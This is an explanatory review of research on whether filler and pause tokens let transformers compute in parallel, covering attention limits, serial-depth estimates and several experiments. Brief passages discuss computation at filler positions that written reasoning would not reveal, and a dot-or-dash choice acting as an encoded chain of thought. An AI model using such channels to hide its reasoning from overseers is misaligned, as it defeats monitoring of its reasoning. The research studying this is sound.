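# Whether extra token positions let language models run computation in parallel

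## What an extra token position gives a transformer

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and answers a question by predicting one token after another. Almost all current models are transformers, which do a fixed amount of computation on each token. A longer text therefore gets more computation, even if the added text is meaningless, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Researchers call such padding filler tokens. Since 2023 they have studied whether models can use the extra computation, and what they could compute with it. One early conjecture is that a model contains many rough rules of thumb that work independently, and that filler gives it room to run more of them at once. How far that is possible depends on which parts of the network can pass results to which others.

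### Layers, positions and the direction of reading

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as a row of columns, one for each token position, or slot in the text. Each column starts with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the sequence. The vector had 512 entries in the original 2017 transformer and has thousands in large models. It passes up through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. At the top of the last column, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen from those scores. One run through all the layers, ending in such a prediction, is called a forward pass.

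A layer has two main parts. The feedforward network works on each position separately, using the same weights everywhere. Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. For position i, it compares a vector called a query with a key vector from each position up to i, turns the comparisons into weights α that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of a further set of vectors, the values v:

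a_i = Σ α_ij v_j, over all positions j ≤ i

The condition j ≤ i means that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Without it, a model in training would have access to the next word it is supposed to predict. The restriction also keeps later context out of each position's vector. In one of the textbook's examples, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector at "it" cannot use "tired" to identify whether "it" refers to the chicken or the road, because "tired" comes later.

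Later positions cannot change an earlier position's keys and values, so software computes them once and stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. Later positions use this cache to read what earlier ones computed.

Attention at each layer works on the output of the layer below. Let h(i, n) be the residual stream at position i after layer n. Then h(i, n) depends only on h(1, n−1), h(2, n−1) and so on up to h(i, n−1). For example, position 80 at layer 10 can use the residual stream at position 30 after layer 9, but not after layer 10 or any later layer, even though position 30 comes earlier in the text. Each step in a chain of dependent results therefore moves up one layer, whichever positions the chain passes through. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe the permitted paths as going up or to the right,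 never down.

Each serial step in a computation needs the result of the one before it, so the number of layers limits how many serial steps a transformer can run in one forward pass. Parallel steps do not need each other's results, so the network can carry them out at the same layer in different positions.

### Counting the extra work

Suppose a model has 60 layers and the question takes up 50 positions. If we count one layer's computation at one position as one block, the model computes 50 × 60 = 3,000 blocks before it answers. Adding 100 filler tokens after the question raises the count to 150 × 60 = 9,000. The longest chain of dependent blocks is still 60, because the added positions pass through the same 60 layers.

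Suppose the model instead writes 100 tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). It chooses each token at the top of one column, and that token enters at the bottom of the next, so a result that took 60 layers to reach can go through all 60 again. The number of blocks is the same as with filler, but the longest sequence of dependent steps now runs through 101 forward passes.

| What stands before the answer | Positions | Blocks | Longest chain, in layers |
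|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 50 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Question and 100 filler tokens | 150 | 9,000 | 60 |
| Question and 100 tokens of reasoning | 150 | 9,000 | 6,060 |

*Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) derives how much computation its own kind of extra token adds. If the model processes m such tokens together, they add parallel operations in proportion to m. If it generates them one after another, they also add sequential operations in proportion to m times the number of layers.

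In a standard transformer, written tokens are the only channel from the later layers back to the earlier ones, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress. Each token carries only about 17 bits, since it is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 items, whereas the residual stream holds thousands of numbers. A fixed sequence of filler tokens sends nothing back, because the tokens are the same whatever the top layer held. If the model could choose between a dot and a dash, it could send one bit back to the first layer with each choice, and the filler would then be an encoded chain of thought.

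*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers to illustrate what a model could do with 6,000 more blocks but a chain of the same length. The usual method, Euclid's algorithm, is serial. For 352 and 128, it divides 352 by 128, leaving 96, then 128 by 96, leaving 32, then 96 by 32, leaving no remainder, so the answer is 32. Each division needs the previous remainder, so extra token positions would not shorten the process. A cruder method suits filler tokens much better. An early layer assigns a different candidate divisor to each filler position, the middle layers test at every position in parallel whether the candidate divides both numbers, and a later layer collects the results and keeps the largest divisor that passed.

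The 9,000 blocks in the example are the computation available, and a model may well leave most of the added blocks unused. The answer position needs layers left in which to read the results, so work that finishes in the last layer at a filler position is wasted, because no later position can read it and the prediction it produces is for a token that is already fixed. The filler positions also all see the same question. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that they differ only in the filler token itself and in the information about position. A model has to have learned to use those small differences to divide the work. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gives a reason to expect this to be difficult. The methods a model learns from written reasoning generally take steps that depend on earlier results for the particular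 problem, which does not fit the parallel structure of filler.

Filler columns can compute on the question only if they come after it. The answer position can then read their keys and values. Attention only reaches backwards, so the vectors in filler columns before the question are identical whatever the question is. For this reason, a participant in a discussion at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, replied that filler at the beginning of the prompt would not improve performance. If an experiment did find an effect from filler at the beginning, that effect would need an explanation other than extra work on the question.

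### How firm the limit is

The limit of 60 counts layers, and a 60-layer model may perform well under 60 useful serial steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports an experiment with linear maps from the residual stream of a shallow model to that of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

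The order of the layers matters too. A commenter on *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* gives the example of asking a model when Barack Obama's wife was born. To answer in one forward pass, the model has to identify her in an earlier layer than the one that supplies her birth date. If the layers that hold these two facts are in the wrong order, a wider network doesn't help. If the model writes down her name first, it starts again from the first layer and can use any layer to find the date.

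Extra width can still help with problems that look serial. Another comment on the same post argues that a step too big for three layers at one position might fit into three layers if many positions share the work, which leaves more layers for later steps. The post itself describes a second way, in which the model computes a dependent step for every possible outcome of the earlier step at once, then discards all but one result. Done naively, the number of branches grows very fast, and five steps with ten possible outcomes each would need 100,000. But this could work for short problems, so a gain from filler on a multi-step question doesn't prove that the model has gained serial depth.

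Strictly speaking, the longest path does grow a little with the length of the text. Adding up n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, and attention adds over all earlier positions. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count depth in operations with two inputs and estimate it for a standard transformer as

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

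where L is the number of layers, d the length of the residual vector, S the number of positions, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers, going from 50 to 150 positions raises the estimate from 4,260 to 4,380. That is less than 3 percent, while the number of blocks triples. The bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, grows even more slowly: it is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for T tokens, so three times as many tokens add about 13 operations. In both cases the growth consists of more rounds of addition inside attention. The model gets no further layers of learned processing.

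In a recurrent network, by contrast, each position receives a state from the one before it, so filler would add serial steps. The same is true of designs that feed one position's final vector directly into the next as input, without turning it into a word. Looped transformers, which send each position through the same layers more than once, differ less from ordinary transformers. Raschka, who writes on language-model architectures, describes one called Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose 22 layers run twice and so act as 44. Looping raises the limit on serial steps for every position, but filler does not raise it further unless an early pass at one position can read the stored results of a later pass at a previous position.

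This may be relevant to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Astra uses looping, along with OpenAI's reply that it had limited the extent. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but notes that Pachocki's remark would also fit a model with more ordinary layers.

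### Filler tokens, pause tokens and problem repeats

To measure what extra positions contribute, an experimenter has to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. The usual measure is no-CoT accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when it must answer at once. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tells the model to give just the number, with no explanation. Where the provider allows it, Greenblatt also begins the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the answer has to follow directly. Many recent models did gain from the added filler tokens or problem repeats in these tests.

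Filler tokens are a fixed, uninformative sequence between the question and the answer, such as dots, a count or the alphabet. Greenblatt adds a line after the problem that counts from 1 to N, and mentions in the instructions that this line gives extra space to process the problem. N only roughly matches the number of added positions, because some models use separate tokens for the spaces and the prompt format adds a few filler-like tokens of its own, even in the condition without filler. In Sachan's earlier experiments, the model had to write the count itself before answering, which added a small task.

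Pause tokens are special filler tokens that a model has learned to use in training. A model that succeeds with them shows what training can teach, whereas a gain from ordinary filler shows an ability the model already had. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use the term more broadly, for any padding with filler tokens. They say padding allows "wider" parallel computation, while a chain of thought allows deeper sequential computation, and they note that padding is strictly less powerful.

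Problem repeats are extra copies of the question, used in place of filler. Like filler, they add positions, but they also let the model process each word of the question with the whole question already in context. In a second copy of the sentence about the chicken, for example, the vector at "it" can include information from "tired" in the first copy. A gain from repeats might therefore come from a better reading of the question as much as from the additional positions, so it is weaker evidence about parallel computation than an equal gain from filler.

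Three questions about filler are easy to confuse: whether it helps, whether it helps by allowing parallel computation, and whether the computations that run in parallel are independent heuristics. A rise in no-CoT accuracy shows only that filler helps. The added text might change how a model responds to the prompt without the model computing anything useful at the filler positions. Showing parallel computation requires evidence about what the model computes at those positions and whether the answer depends on it.

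Even then, it would be unclear whether the model was using heuristics, which are rough rules inside a model that push towards some answers and are right only part of the time. Trial division spread over filler positions is parallel computation without heuristics, since each position performs an exact test as part of a single method. With a product such as 47 × 86, however, one rule might supply the last digit while another independently supplied a rough size, and a model with more positions might apply more such rules before it had to answer. Both approaches would raise accuracy through parallel work, so telling them apart requires a different kind of experiment.

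## 2023: the independent-heuristics hypothesis and the first negative tests

Researchers first gave language models meaningless tokens to find out why written reasoning helps. A chain of thought supplies useful intermediate results, but it also adds positions, and the positions alone might account for some of the gain. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They prompted two large models to write a row of dots before the answer, with one dot for each character in the equation that solves the problem. The models did about as well as when they answered directly. However, the rows were short, with about ten dots for an equation such as 5 + 6 = 11.

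### Dots in place of reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this test to more tasks and a range of lengths. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reaches its answer. If dots raised accuracy as reasoning does, the model might be doing useful work at those positions that someone reading its written steps would miss.

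They tested a 175-billion-parameter model, tuned to act as an assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 chains of thought. They then replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, each a space followed by three dots, and asked for the most likely answer. They increased the number of filler tokens in steps of five, from zero to the length of the longest chain.

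Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight tasks, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA as the filler got longer. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few sequences of filler. They conclude that extra computation alone does not explain why reasoning helps.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much the model's accuracy could have improved. The table gives its accuracy with and without real reasoning.

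| Task | Subject | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28 | 43 | +15.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 59 | 63 | +4.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68 | 71 | +3.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82 | 84 | +2.7 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Grade-school science, harder | 88 | 90 | +2.3 |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 42 | 43 | +1.0 |
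| ARC (Easy) | Grade-school science | 96 | 96 | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag | Completing a text | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |

Reasoning added more than five points only on AQuA. It changed little on the other tasks, so it is unsurprising that dots did nothing there. Several of those tasks mostly test knowledge, and extra positions can't supply a fact the model never learned. The AQuA result is more informative because reasoning added 15 points and the dots added none, so the gain came from what the model wrote.

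The choice of filler may also matter, because identical dots give a model little to tell one position from another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the dots test to measure faithfulness, and follows later work that found non-repeating filler more reliable for that purpose.

### Rough heuristics and a search for divisors

Lanham's experiments inspired a small study by Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, published in August 2023 as *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*. Before presenting the results, Sachan discusses why filler might help and gives the first statement of the independent-heuristics hypothesis. Sachan writes that there are likely to be tasks on which language models have "rough heuristics that operate independently", and that running them in parallel could improve performance. Sachan gives no example of such a heuristic, but generalises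 the idea from the search for a greatest common divisor, in which each filler position tests one candidate.

Sachan's example prompt includes the pair 480 and 390, whose greatest common divisor is 30. Euclid's method takes three divisions that must be done in order, with remainders of 90, 30 and 0. Testing one candidate divisor at each token position takes a single round of checks.

This method saves serial steps but needs many positions. The common divisors of 480 and 390 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30. With ten positions testing the numbers 1 to 10, the method would wrongly return 10. With 15 to 29 positions it would return 15, and it would need at least 30 positions to return the correct answer, 30.

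Sachan's example prompt tells the model to count to 10. If each number in the count tested one divisor, the method would fail on all four pairs in the prompt:

| Pair | Divisions in Euclid's method | Greatest common divisor | Largest common divisor up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 352 | 3 | 32 | 8 |
| 480 and 390 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| 1014 and 624 | 5 | 78 | 6 |
| 1200 and 2175 | 4 | 75 | 5 |

The experiments varied the length of the filler, so longer counts could have reached some of these divisors. With ten positions, a cleverer method could also find that 2, 3 and 5 divide both 480 and 390, then multiply those factors to get 30. But the multiplication would take further layers, and the method would still fail on 1014 and 624, because their greatest common divisor, 78, has 13 as a factor.

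*Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (Charton, 2023) gives a better example of a rough heuristic than trial division, which is exact. Charton trained small transformers only to compute greatest common divisors, without filler. Each model learned a set of divisors and answered with the largest one that divided both numbers. When the numbers were in base 10, the set contained only products of 2s and 5s, which a model can test by looking at the last digits. If the true answer was 30, the model answered 10, because it had not learned to test for 3. The model got 84.7 percent of random pairs right because most pairs have a small greatest common divisor, but it could correctly give only 13 of the answers from 1 to 100. Charton inferred the method from inputs and outputs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model ran its tests in parallel.

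Sachan's second guess was about adding a list of numbers. A model might have a noisy addition function, and filler might let it repeat the addition and average the results. If the true sum is 47 and four positions get 45, 48, 49 and 46, their average is 47. This only works if the positions make different errors, because averaging can't remove an error they all share.

In the first guess, a model applies several different rules to one question in parallel, while in the second it applies the same rule several times in parallel. Sachan did not put much weight on the second guess and included it mainly to show how unintuitive it would be if filler helped on a wide variety of tasks.

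### Sachan's tests

Sachan tried four kinds of filler: counting to n, the first n letters of the alphabet, n groups of dots, and stock openings such as "Certainly, I can assist you with that". The dots and stock openings did poorly in early trials, so Sachan dropped them. Each prompt gave three worked examples, with filler between the question and the answer, and then a new question. The model had to write the filler itself. Sachan preferred this to putting the filler in the prompt because it looks more like a chain of thought.

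The first set of experiments used four maths tasks:

- word problems from the GSM8K test set
- the next term in a quadratic sequence
- the greatest common divisor of two numbers
- the sum of 10 to 15 numbers, each between −30 and 30

GPT-4 did all four, while GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 did only some. Neither GPT-3.5 nor Claude 2 gained from filler, and both often made mistakes in it, such as skipping a number when counting to 20. Their results are weak evidence about whether extra positions help, because any benefit had to outweigh the difficulty of also producing the filler.

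GPT-4 did not improve on the quadratic sequences. Its results on addition and common divisors went up and down without an obvious trend, although Sachan concludes that addition improved weakly. On GSM8K, however, its accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. The gain was highly significant under McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where filler changed the outcome and compares how many went from wrong to right with how many went from right to wrong. A slightly different prompt produced a similar gain.

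Sachan ran a second set of experiments on the older GPT-3 models because their interface reported the probability of each likely answer, which the interfaces of the newer models did not. Probabilities can reveal a small effect that accuracy misses, because a model may become more confident in the right answer without changing its choice. GPT-3 also came in several sizes, so a benefit that grew with size might have been visible. On thirteen tasks from Big Bench Hard, a collection of problems that often need several steps of reasoning, Sachan found no benefit from filler.

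### The dispute over GPT-4

The GSM8K result surprised Sachan and started an argument in the comments. The writer Gwern Branwen thought that filler should never help, because a fixed string of tokens contains no information about the task and can't store intermediate results as written reasoning does. Another commenter replied that the model could still do useful work in the residual stream at the filler positions. Gwern accepted that this was possible, but did not think it explained the data. He argued that if extra positions helped by themselves, they ought to help almost every model on many tasks. Here they had helped only one model on one task.

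This objection assumes that any transformer can use extra positions as soon as it has them. But a model may have to learn how, and one commenter suggested that GPT-4 was just large enough to have learned. Gwern found this explanation too convenient, since Claude 2 was nearly as capable as GPT-4.

Gwern suggested two other explanations. The first was that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a trained model using ratings of its answers, had damaged GPT-4's performance on problems like those in GSM8K. Strange filler would make the prompt unlike anything in the tuning data, so the model would rely on what it had learned from its earlier training on text. Filler would then recover a lost ability without giving the model any useful extra computation.

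Sachan replied that it was not obvious why strange text should push a model towards its earlier training, and that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had been through similar tuning without showing the effect. Gwern answered that Claude's tuning, which relies on feedback from an AI, does less damage, and that GPT-3.5 might have been too weak for any damage to be visible.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains evidence for both sides. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF, which is evidence against general damage from RLHF. But a commenter noticed that its score on one calculus exam was nine points lower after RLHF, and Gwern took this as support, because the exam was mathematical and the drop was about as large as the GSM8K gain. The report does not compare GSM8K scores before and after RLHF. It does say that OpenAI included part of the GSM8K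 training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, so GSM8K was an unusual benchmark for this model, even though Sachan used the separate test questions.

Gwern also ran a quick test on GPT-3.5, which tended to write rhyming poems even when asked not to. Without filler, one of six poems didn't rhyme. With about 30 lines of the letter "a" before the request, four of five didn't. Eleven poems is a very small sample, but the model couldn't have used the filler tokens to work on the request, because they came before it. If the effect is real, filler can change how a tuned model behaves without adding computation on the question.

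Gwern's second explanation relied on the common belief that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. Unusual filler might send a question to better experts than it would otherwise reach. OpenAI had published nothing about the architecture, so nobody in the discussion could check. Sachan doubted that training would leave the routing of ordinary maths problems so inefficient that odd text could add 10 points.

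More than two years later, Greenblatt tested GPT-4 again for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. With filler, its accuracy went from 16.6 to 16.9 percent on a set of easy competition problems and from 10.5 to 10.3 percent on generated arithmetic. GPT-4 therefore had no general ability to do maths better with filler, whatever happened on GSM8K. Greenblatt also tested two models that are known to be mixtures of experts, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B. They gained 2.2 and 1.1 points on the competition problems, and neither changed significantly on the arithmetic. Being a mixture of experts is therefore not enough to produce a gain of 10 points.

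The new tests did not include GSM8K, and Greenblatt's prompts differed from Sachan's by supplying the count and giving ten worked examples instead of three. So the original gain has no established explanation. It could have come from tuning, routing, something particular to GSM8K, or actual computation at the filler positions.

One commenter proposed a more direct test, replacing the model's internal vectors at the filler positions for one question with those from another. If accuracy fell, the model must have been using the original vectors. Sachan had already considered this, but thought the model might copy details of the question into the filler positions and solve the problem there, much as it would have done without filler. Swapping the vectors would then lower accuracy even if the extra positions had added nothing. Outsiders also could not run the experiment on GPT-4, because they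 had no access to its internal vectors.

### Serial tasks and unlearned methods

Sachan acknowledged that most of the tasks were poor tests of parallel computation. Most word problems and many of the Big Bench Hard tasks have steps that depend on earlier results. Sachan thought that choosing Big Bench Hard had probably been a mistake.

Sachan also counted addition as serial, but this depends on the method. Adding 15 numbers one at a time takes 14 dependent steps, whereas adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only four rounds. In a separate experiment, Lanham and colleagues show a chain of thought in which their model added eight numbers by grouping them into four pairs, adding each pair, and then adding the four results. A model that could do the same internally might well make use of extra positions. The lack of a clear gain on addition is therefore harder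 to dismiss than the lack of one on Big Bench Hard, though GPT-4 may have added the numbers in some other way.

The results also differ from what we would expect if the parallel account were right. GPT-4 showed no clear trend on common divisors, the task for which Sachan had a parallel method. The only strong gain came on word problems, which Sachan considered serial. This doesn't refute the account, because a model can't use a method it never learned, even if the method would work in principle. A model wouldn't learn from ordinary text to treat the seventh number in a count as an instruction to test for divisibility by 7.

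The 2023 tests could not establish a limit on transformers in general, a point *Let's Think Dot by Dot* makes about both studies. The models might have failed because transformers can't use filler, because training rarely leads them to a solution that does, or because they were too small. It was also unclear whether filler could help on these tasks at all. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) recounts that several later models gain from filler without special training, so size or training did turn out to matter. The 2023 tests support the narrower claim that these models got little or nothing from filler on most of these tasks, and that the benefit of written reasoning did not come simply from its length.

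The null results are even weaker evidence against the independent-heuristics hypothesis. A model could have dozens of heuristics and already run them all at the positions of the question, so filler would add nothing. It could also have heuristics that it never learned to spread over filler positions. Neither study looked for separate rules inside a model or chose tasks on which such rules were known to exist. Repeated noisy arithmetic or Gwern's explanations could account for GPT-4's gain on GSM8K just as well as independent heuristics could.

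Sachan suggested trying tasks better suited to parallel work and training a model to use filler. Oam Patel had already tried something similar with a toy transformer that computed greatest common divisors, and reported a significant improvement. Sachan was unsure whether the result would replicate. Gwern thought a replication would matter if Patel had used one fixed filler token, because the improvement in a toy model couldn't come from escaping the effects of RLHF or from changing which experts the model used.

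## Late 2023 and 2024: small models trained to use extra positions

The models in the 2023 tests had not been trained with filler. Two months after Sachan's post, *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trained language models with a fixed pause token. These models had no RLHF and no specialised experts, so neither of Gwern's explanations for GPT-4's gain could apply to them.

### Pause tokens in both stages of training

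Goyal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters and 24 layers, and another with 130 million parameters and 12 layers. In pretraining, the long first stage on general text, they inserted pause tokens at random points in web pages, filling 10 percent of the positions. They trained the models to predict the words that followed the pauses, but not the pauses themselves. The pause models and the ordinary models each processed 200 billion tokens, so the pause models were trained on 10 percent less real text.

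In finetuning, a shorter second stage of training on a single task, the researchers put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. They ignored the model's predictions until it had processed the last pause. To separate the effects of the two stages, they also trained models with pauses in only one stage or in neither.

The table gives the larger model's scores. Where finetuning included pauses, it shows the better of the scores with 10 and 50 pauses. All scores are percentages, but on some tasks partly correct answers earn credit.

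| Task | Subject | No pauses | Pretraining only | Finetuning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Finding a phrase in a passage | 36.4 | 38.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 26.9 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions | Recalling facts | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 16.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions | Recalling facts | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
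| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 29.9 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 7.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA | Everyday physics | 73.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag | Completing a text | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the larger model improved on every task except HellaSwag. The gain on SQuAD was by far the largest. On GSM8K it was only one point, about as much as the results varied between finetuning runs. The smaller model improved on six tasks, but not on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the capacity to do many different things at the added positions.

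On most tasks, the model improved because it had pauses before the answer, rather than because pretraining with pauses had produced a better model. When only pretraining included pauses, the gains were clear on just two tasks, CoQA and PhysicalIQA. When Goyal and colleagues removed the pauses before the answer from a model pretrained and finetuned with pauses, its performance dropped sharply. The model may have lost useful computation, but the prompt format was also one that had never appeared in finetuning.

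Putting the pauses before the question gave a score of 44.0 on SQuAD, worse than the 55.9 from putting them after it but still better than using no pauses. The pauses at the front could still attend to the question because, in these tasks, the model could attend across the whole prompt in both directions. In an ordinary transformer, positions before the question can't attend to it, so the gain would be puzzling.

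Adding ten pause tokens after a 100-token question takes about as much extra computation as adding two layers to a 24-layer model. Goyal and colleagues argue that two extra layers would not normally bring a gain like the one on SQuAD, but they didn't train a deeper model to check.

Their explanation is that pauses make the computation wider, and they support it with a theorem about a two-layer transformer. Suppose a question has 4 possible answers and 5 pieces of evidence, and the model must compare every answer with every piece of evidence. These 20 comparisons are independent of one another. If each position can make one comparison in the first layer, the 9 positions holding the answers and evidence are too few. Adding 11 pause tokens brings the total to 20 positions, and the second layer can combine the results. In general, a task with N independent operations on L inputs needs N − L pauses,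 provided the attention weights have enough capacity to give each position its own pair of inputs.

The theorem assumes that a position can do only one such operation per layer. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends mostly on their assumptions, and that a model with more layers could spread the comparisons over several layers. They did not look inside the trained models to see whether different pauses made different comparisons.

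### Pauses in finetuning alone

Adding pauses only in finetuning gave mixed results. The larger model improved on about five tasks but got worse on GSM8K and Web Questions. Most of the gains were smaller than those from using pauses in both pretraining and finetuning. Adding 10 or 50 dots to a model that had never trained with pauses did not help, as in Lanham's experiments.

Goyal and colleagues conjecture that ordinary pretraining biases a model to be "quick". The model has to predict the next word at every position, so pretraining does little to teach it to delay an answer and use several positions to compute it. Finetuning may be too short to change this. The conjecture fits their results, but they did not test it separately.

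Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, got more consistent gains from finetuning alone, starting with models that others had pretrained without pauses. They put pauses at the end of each reasoning step in written solutions and did not train the models to predict the pauses. Compared with finetuning on the same solutions without pauses, this raised the average score on five sets of maths problems from 27.1 to 33.4 percent for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from 64.5 to 66.1 percent for a Qwen model with 8 billion. More than half of the Llama gain came from one of the five sets.

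These gains may have little to do with extra computation. Kim and colleagues argue that pauses change how finetuning alters the model's weights, so that the model loses less of what it learned in pretraining. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer on one family of number sequences and then on another. It learned the second family equally well with and without pauses, but its error on the first family was about four times as high without them. They also report gains from a form of reinforcement learning that used pauses only when updating the weights, not when the model wrote its answers. Pauses can therefore improve a model even if it doesn't use them for computation when it answers.

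### The 3SUM task

On benchmarks such as SQuAD, it is unclear what a model would compute at the extra positions. For *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman designed two artificial tasks in which the useful parallel work is known in advance.

In the main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short strings of digits and has to decide whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three strings qualify because their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

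A list of 14 strings contains 14 × 13 × 12 / 6 = 364 different triples. The model was a small version of Meta's Llama, with 34 million parameters and four layers. Each layer had six attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism with their own weights, so a single position gets only 24 readings of other positions. Each reading is a weighted average, so a head that reads many strings at once blurs their values together. Twenty-four such readings are far too few to check 364 triples one by one. The positions of the strings can share the work, but each can use only the strings up to its own place in the list.

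With filler, the model can work through pairs instead. The 14 strings form 91 pairs, and a dot can add up one pair in a single layer. If a dot adds 10 and 73, it gets 83, and only 27 would complete the triple. In the next layer, the dot can search the whole list for 27, because attention compares a query with all earlier keys at once. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

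Pfau and colleagues trained the model from scratch on 10 million examples. Half of them included a chain of thought that listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order, and the other half had dots in its place. They trained a separate model to answer immediately, and gave it 25 passes through the data instead of 5 so that it had ample opportunity to learn.

With six strings of three digits, both models learned the task. As the lists got longer, the model without filler did worse. With 12 strings it got 66 percent right, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near-random, while the model got 100 percent with either dots or a written chain of thought. Longer strings had a similar effect. With eight strings, the model without filler fell behind only when each string had six digits, but with ten strings it fell behind at three digits.

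The evidence for a limit without filler is that training worked on short lists but failed on longer ones. These results do not prove that a four-layer transformer can't solve 12 strings without filler. Pfau and colleagues discuss a theoretical estimate that would allow even a small transformer to handle lists of up to 10,000 strings, but they consider it unrealistic because it ignores what a model can learn in practice.

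### A question that comes last

In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs of strings that add up to zero. Matching two strings would be easy in a single forward pass, so the task shifts every digit by a random amount. For example, 17 and 93 form a matching pair but might appear in the list as 31 and 44. Only the last token of the input identifies which of ten possible sets of shifts applies, so the model can't undo the shifts while it processes the list.

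The positions after that last token can undo them. Here the filler was the disguised list again, with dots in between, so it was closer to a repeat of the problem than to a plain row of dots. The table gives the best of five training runs for each condition because results varied widely between runs.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 63 |
| No intermediate tokens | 78.7 |
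| Filler | 93.6 |
| Chain of thought | 95.1 |

The model without intermediate tokens reached 75 percent after its first pass through the data and barely improved after that. Pfau and colleagues conclude that it learned little beyond the statistics of the answers. Filler gave about 90 percent of the benefit of a written chain of thought. The task resembles the common situation in which a question follows a long document.

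### How identical dots do different work

All the dots in 3SUM are the same token, so their input vectors differ only in position information. This is enough to determine what each dot should compute if the work is divided the same way for every problem. The first dot can always add the first and second strings, the next dot the first and third, and so on. The model can store in its weights which two strings the dot at each position should read. Pfau and colleagues made this easier by adding explicit position labels to the strings and the chain of thought.

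Other researchers suspected that the shared vector causes problems in less tailored settings. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024) found that similar added tokens helped only marginally and consistently did worse than a chain of thought. They suggest that because one vector has to serve in every context, it receives inconsistent signals in training. *Seq-VCR* (2024) tested two, four, six and eight pause tokens on the multiplication of four-digit and five-digit numbers. The best number of pauses did not depend on the difficulty, although the five-digit task involves 25 products of single digits rather than 16 and so might be expected to benefit from more pauses. *Seq-VCR* used two pauses throughout, and also suggests that the shared vector may be a problem. The 3SUM result shows that a shared vector need not prevent a model from dividing up the work, at least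 when the model has clear information about position.

Pfau and colleagues also tested whether the dots held anything relevant to the answer. They froze all of a model trained on inputs of 14 strings and 184 dots except its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to give the answer from shorter rows of dots, once for each length. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98 percent with 60 percent of them, or about 110 dots. This is slightly more than the 91 pairs that the model has to add.

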